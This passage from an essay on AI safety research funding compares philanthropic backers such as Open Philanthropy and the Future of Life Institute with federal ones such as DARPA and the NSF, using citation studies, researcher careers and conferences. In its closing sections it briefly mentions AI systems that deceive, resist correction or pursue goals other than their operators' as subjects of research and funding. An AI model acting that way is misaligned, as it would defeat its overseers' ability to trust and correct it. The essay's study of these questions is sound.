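The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, grouped papers into clusters based on their citations to one another. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for clusters with many papers on robustness, interpretability or *reward learning*, in which a system learns its objective from people. They found eight, with 15,197 papers in total: 6,154 in the robustness clusters, 5,004 in interpretability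 and 4,039 in reward learning.

Toner and Acharya took these categories partly from Open Philanthropy's description of its fellowship, so they were looking for subjects that interested the philanthropic side. They found mostly ordinary computer science. The largest cluster was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. DARPA's GARD programme was also about these. Much of the reward learning research was about robots that learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya thought the researchers often had motives other than the difficulty of specifying a goal, such as making robots respond better to individual users.

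Writing about AI risk itself formed a separate cluster of 1,268 papers and books. Its four most-cited works included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The second is surprising because the paper was meant to turn worries about advanced AI into technical problems for machine learning researchers. By 2022 its citations still tied it more closely to books about the future of AI than to the technical clusters. This is the best evidence in the citation data that people worried about advanced AI had a separate literature.

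The map probably misses some government research. Toner and Acharya rejected one cluster because only about 15% of its papers concerned interpretability and they found no common theme. The cluster included papers on negotiation, English classes and after-action review, the Army procedure that Oregon State's researchers had adapted for DARPA. A search for machine learning papers could easily miss research that borrowed from psychology or military training.

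A literature review can miss the philanthropic side in the same way. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers linked to 11 influential ones, and selected 383 in all. They sorted these by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, while the smallest, "undesirable behavior", included corrigibility, self-modifying machines and existential risk. They concluded that AI safety was largely a continuation of older safety engineering.

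That is a fair description of the papers they read, but their method made such a finding more likely. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and they left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much alignment research first appeared. Their review does show that a large body of safety research needed no theory of superintelligence. But because they did not examine co-authorship or funders, it cannot show how separate the people who did that research were from those who had such a theory.

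For a later comparison with AI ethics, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) added papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations included MIRI, OpenAI and Russell's Berkeley centre, all of which Open Philanthropy had funded. The 1,780 safety papers still used different vocabulary from the 1,770 ethics papers. For example, "catastrophic" was more typical of the safety papers, while "injustice" was more typical of the ethics papers. The two sets became more alike over time, mainly because the safety papers moved closer to the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent change by making all papers sound similar.

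Papers are hard to sort by funder because the data are poor. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) used the Georgetown clusters to compare the AI research of six large funders, including the NSF, but all six were government-sponsored. ETO, the Georgetown centre's data project, reports in *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* that only about a third of the AI-for-biology papers it examined had any data on funders. If the gaps are similar in AI safety, a count by funder would miss most papers, and it might miss small private grants more often than large federal ones.

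The size of the field depends on the label. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* gives 29,858 articles over five years for "trustworthy AI", the term federal agencies preferred, and about 30,000 for "AI safety". The two sets overlap. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* also counts algorithmic fairness and gender bias as AI safety, which Roytburg and Miller put on the other side of their divide.

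### Researchers with money from both sides

Since the publication data cannot settle the matter, individual careers are a better guide. Several researchers had support from both philanthropy and government during the period:

| Researcher | Philanthropic support | Federal support |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Future of Life Institute, about $340,000; Open Philanthropy, $5,555,550 for his centre | DARPA, $280,000 |
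| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Future of Life Institute, $200,000 | DARPA's Explainable AI programme, as a team member |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Future of Life Institute, $200,000 | DARPA's Explainable AI programme, as a team member |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Future of Life Institute, about $255,000; Open Philanthropy, about $1.3 million | NSF career award |
| Dan Hendrycks, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy fellowship, 2020 | NSF graduate fellowship |

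Fuxin Li, whose 2015 grant funded one of the Future of Life Institute's few projects on deep learning, later joined Dietterich on the Oregon State team, so two of the institute's 37 winners worked on the same DARPA project. Russell also influenced the NSF's 2015 letter about self-monitoring systems, so he helped shape federal research as well as receiving money for it.

These cases rule out a complete separation, but they don't show how common overlap was, because anyone who looks for people with two funders will find some. Estimating it properly would require complete lists of researchers from every programme. DARPA's award records usually name an organisation and perhaps a lead investigator, so a count based on them would miss team members such as Veloso.

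Researchers who had both government and philanthropic funding also did not always study the same subject for each. Veloso's subjects were the closest, since both her funders wanted robots that could explain what they had done. Dietterich's 2015 grant was for recognising situations that a system's designers had not considered, whereas his DARPA-funded team studied how people could judge an AI agent. Liang's career award and Hendrycks's graduate fellowship supported promising scientists in general.

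Almost all the overlap was at large research universities, where a professor could easily work with both sides. MIRI was not on any of the Explainable AI or Assured Autonomy teams, and Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Collins Aerospace won no grants in the competitions run by the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. An institute devoted to superintelligence had little reason to meet a company that certified aircraft.

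### Where they published and met

Presenting at different conferences kept some of these groups apart. The Berkeley and Boeing paper on the taxiing aircraft appeared at a conference on computer-aided verification. Cofer presented his monitors at NASA's conference on formal methods, and Asaadi and colleagues presented their assurance model at one on computer safety and reliability. None of these three conferences is among the 12 that Roytburg and Miller studied or the ten that Silva and Oduro studied. Both studies therefore leave out much of the Assured Autonomy programme, including the people who may have been farthest from alignment research.

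Russell's group published its paper on the cooperative game at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, where many federally funded researchers also presented. Fairness researchers had the general conferences and two of their own, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where Kearns and Roth presented their bias bounties.

The two sides occasionally explained their work in the same publication. *AI Magazine* printed the research priorities by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark and, in 2019, Gunning and Aha's account of Explainable AI. The magazine belongs to the professional association that Dietterich had led, so its readers could follow both programmes without reading a specialist forum.

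Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four things that held it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Much alignment research was posted on such forums.

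They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds forums about AI and the future of humanity, and chooses a career to reduce the risk from AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time she reads papers on making them safer, which other members of the community have posted online. By then the community has influenced her choice of career and much of what she reads, and she may never have applied for a grant.

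Money could expand such a community quickly. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for research, media and organisations in 2022. The fund closed that year, when his exchange went bankrupt. The community outlasted the fund, which suggests that shared funding was not all that connected its members.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study other communities, so their study does not show that AI safety was unusually closed. Verification researchers also had their own meetings and shared methods, and DARPA counted a community, workshops and a competition among the results of Assured Autonomy. The main difference was how newcomers could get their work considered. An unknown researcher could submit a paper to a verification conference for review. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*,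 the AI Alignment Forum, a selective site for alignment research, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Transformer is funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Some alignment researchers saw little need for outside readers. In 2023 David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons colleagues outside universities had given him for avoiding machine learning conferences. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Other reasons were that they did not know how to write papers for these conferences or were too busy.

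### Rules, missions and the choice of people

Funders' rules may explain the separation, since they directed some proposals elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute told applicants that proposals suited to it would generally not suit the NSF or DARPA, and the agencies had exclusions of their own. These rules could separate projects, but they did not stop a researcher from writing two proposals, as Russell did. They mattered more to small organisations, because DARPA's contracts required monthly reports and source code, which a university or defence company could manage much more easily than a small group of mathematicians.

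The joint programme of 2023 is a useful test because it put philanthropic and NSF money under one set of rules. Most of its first awards went to control engineering and assurance, but if separate rules had been the main obstacle, it should have attracted researchers from both sides in similar numbers. The NSF's demand for measurable safety requirements may have contributed to the imbalance. That demand defined what counted as evidence, and it still applied when the funders shared the cost.

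DARPA's users and missions better explain those standards of evidence. DARPA's November 2017 presentation on Explainable AI showed a user asking a machine "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The answers had to help a person do a job, so researchers tested their explanations on people. Silva and Oduro found such human studies in 1.1% of safety papers, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Explainable AI had more in common, at least in its methods, with research on ethics than with research on advanced AI.

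A difference in mission cannot fully explain why the NSF left value learning and loss of control out of its 2015 letter. The NSF had no operators to protect or vehicles to certify, and it could support basic research on almost any scientific question. DARPA's mission changed little between 2017 and 2026, yet by 2026 the agency was asking for research on AI agents whose goals differed from their operators'.

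The effect of how funders selected people is harder to test, because it works slowly and leaves few records. Open Philanthropy looked for individual students and brought them together, whereas DARPA looked for teams that could deliver software, many of them from companies that had worked for it before. Over time, each method would produce a group of people who knew one another and understood what their funder wanted. Hendrycks's two fellowships show that both methods could still lead to the same person, but MIRI's staff and the aviation engineers had no similar overlap.

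Funders' selection of researchers probably did more to widen the separation than to cause it. The student in Ahmed and colleagues' example had chosen her subject before any funder selected her, and Cofer was working in an industry that had certified software for decades. A fellowship or contract gave such people more time to work on subjects they already cared about.

### Disbelief in long-term risk

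In their 2021 retrospective on Explainable AI, Gunning and three colleagues recalled that in 2015 the popular press was full of speculation about superintelligence and a coming "AI apocalypse". They wrote that the apocalypse had since "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity", which they saw as part of a less dramatic and "perhaps" more accurate understanding of AI.

The four included both of the programme's managers and the leader of its evaluation team, so the remark is good evidence of what people who ran the programme thought by its end. It is weaker evidence of why DARPA designed the programme as it did. They evidently knew of the concern about catastrophe, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for leaving it out. But someone who took the danger seriously might have designed the same programme, because analysts and operators needed explanations either way.

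Many academics were also doubtful. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them had regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". These are two people's later recollections, and neither was speaking for an agency. But the NSF relies on academics to review proposals, so widespread doubt would have made alignment research hard to fund even if NSF officials were sympathetic.

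Researchers who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe could still care about safety. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The later survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so a researcher could support safety work and still think superintelligence was nonsense. Part of the increase may come from a difference in how the two surveys defined safety.

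Federal spending fits this combination of views. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that about 6% of the NSF's annual AI funding went to robustness, and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness. All three are useful whether or not AI ever surpasses people. Research on corrigibility is much harder to justify to someone who does not expect a machine to resist correction, and no federal programme of the period was devoted to it.

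Philanthropic funders had a different kind of doubt about conventional research. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy saw some use in verification and robustness work and paid for some of both, but they thought that most AI research aimed at greater capability and that ordinary funders would neglect the long-term problems. Open Philanthropy also thought that some researchers were relabelling existing work as safety. A donor could admire DARPA's research and still leave DARPA to fund it. Federal scepticism about one set of problems and philanthropic interest in neglected ones would therefore have produced much the same division of money.

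Disbelief explains the missing subjects better than rules, missions or selection do, but its effect is hard to separate from that of having nothing to test. In 2016 an official who thought deceptive AI was possible still had no deceptive system to give to an evaluation team. By 2026 DARPA was asking for tests that could detect deception, and there were capable agents to try them on. Officials may have become more worried, or they may only have found that the problem now met their usual standards of evidence. The retrospective had dismissed the idea of an apocalypse, and DARPA's later requests were consistent with that view.
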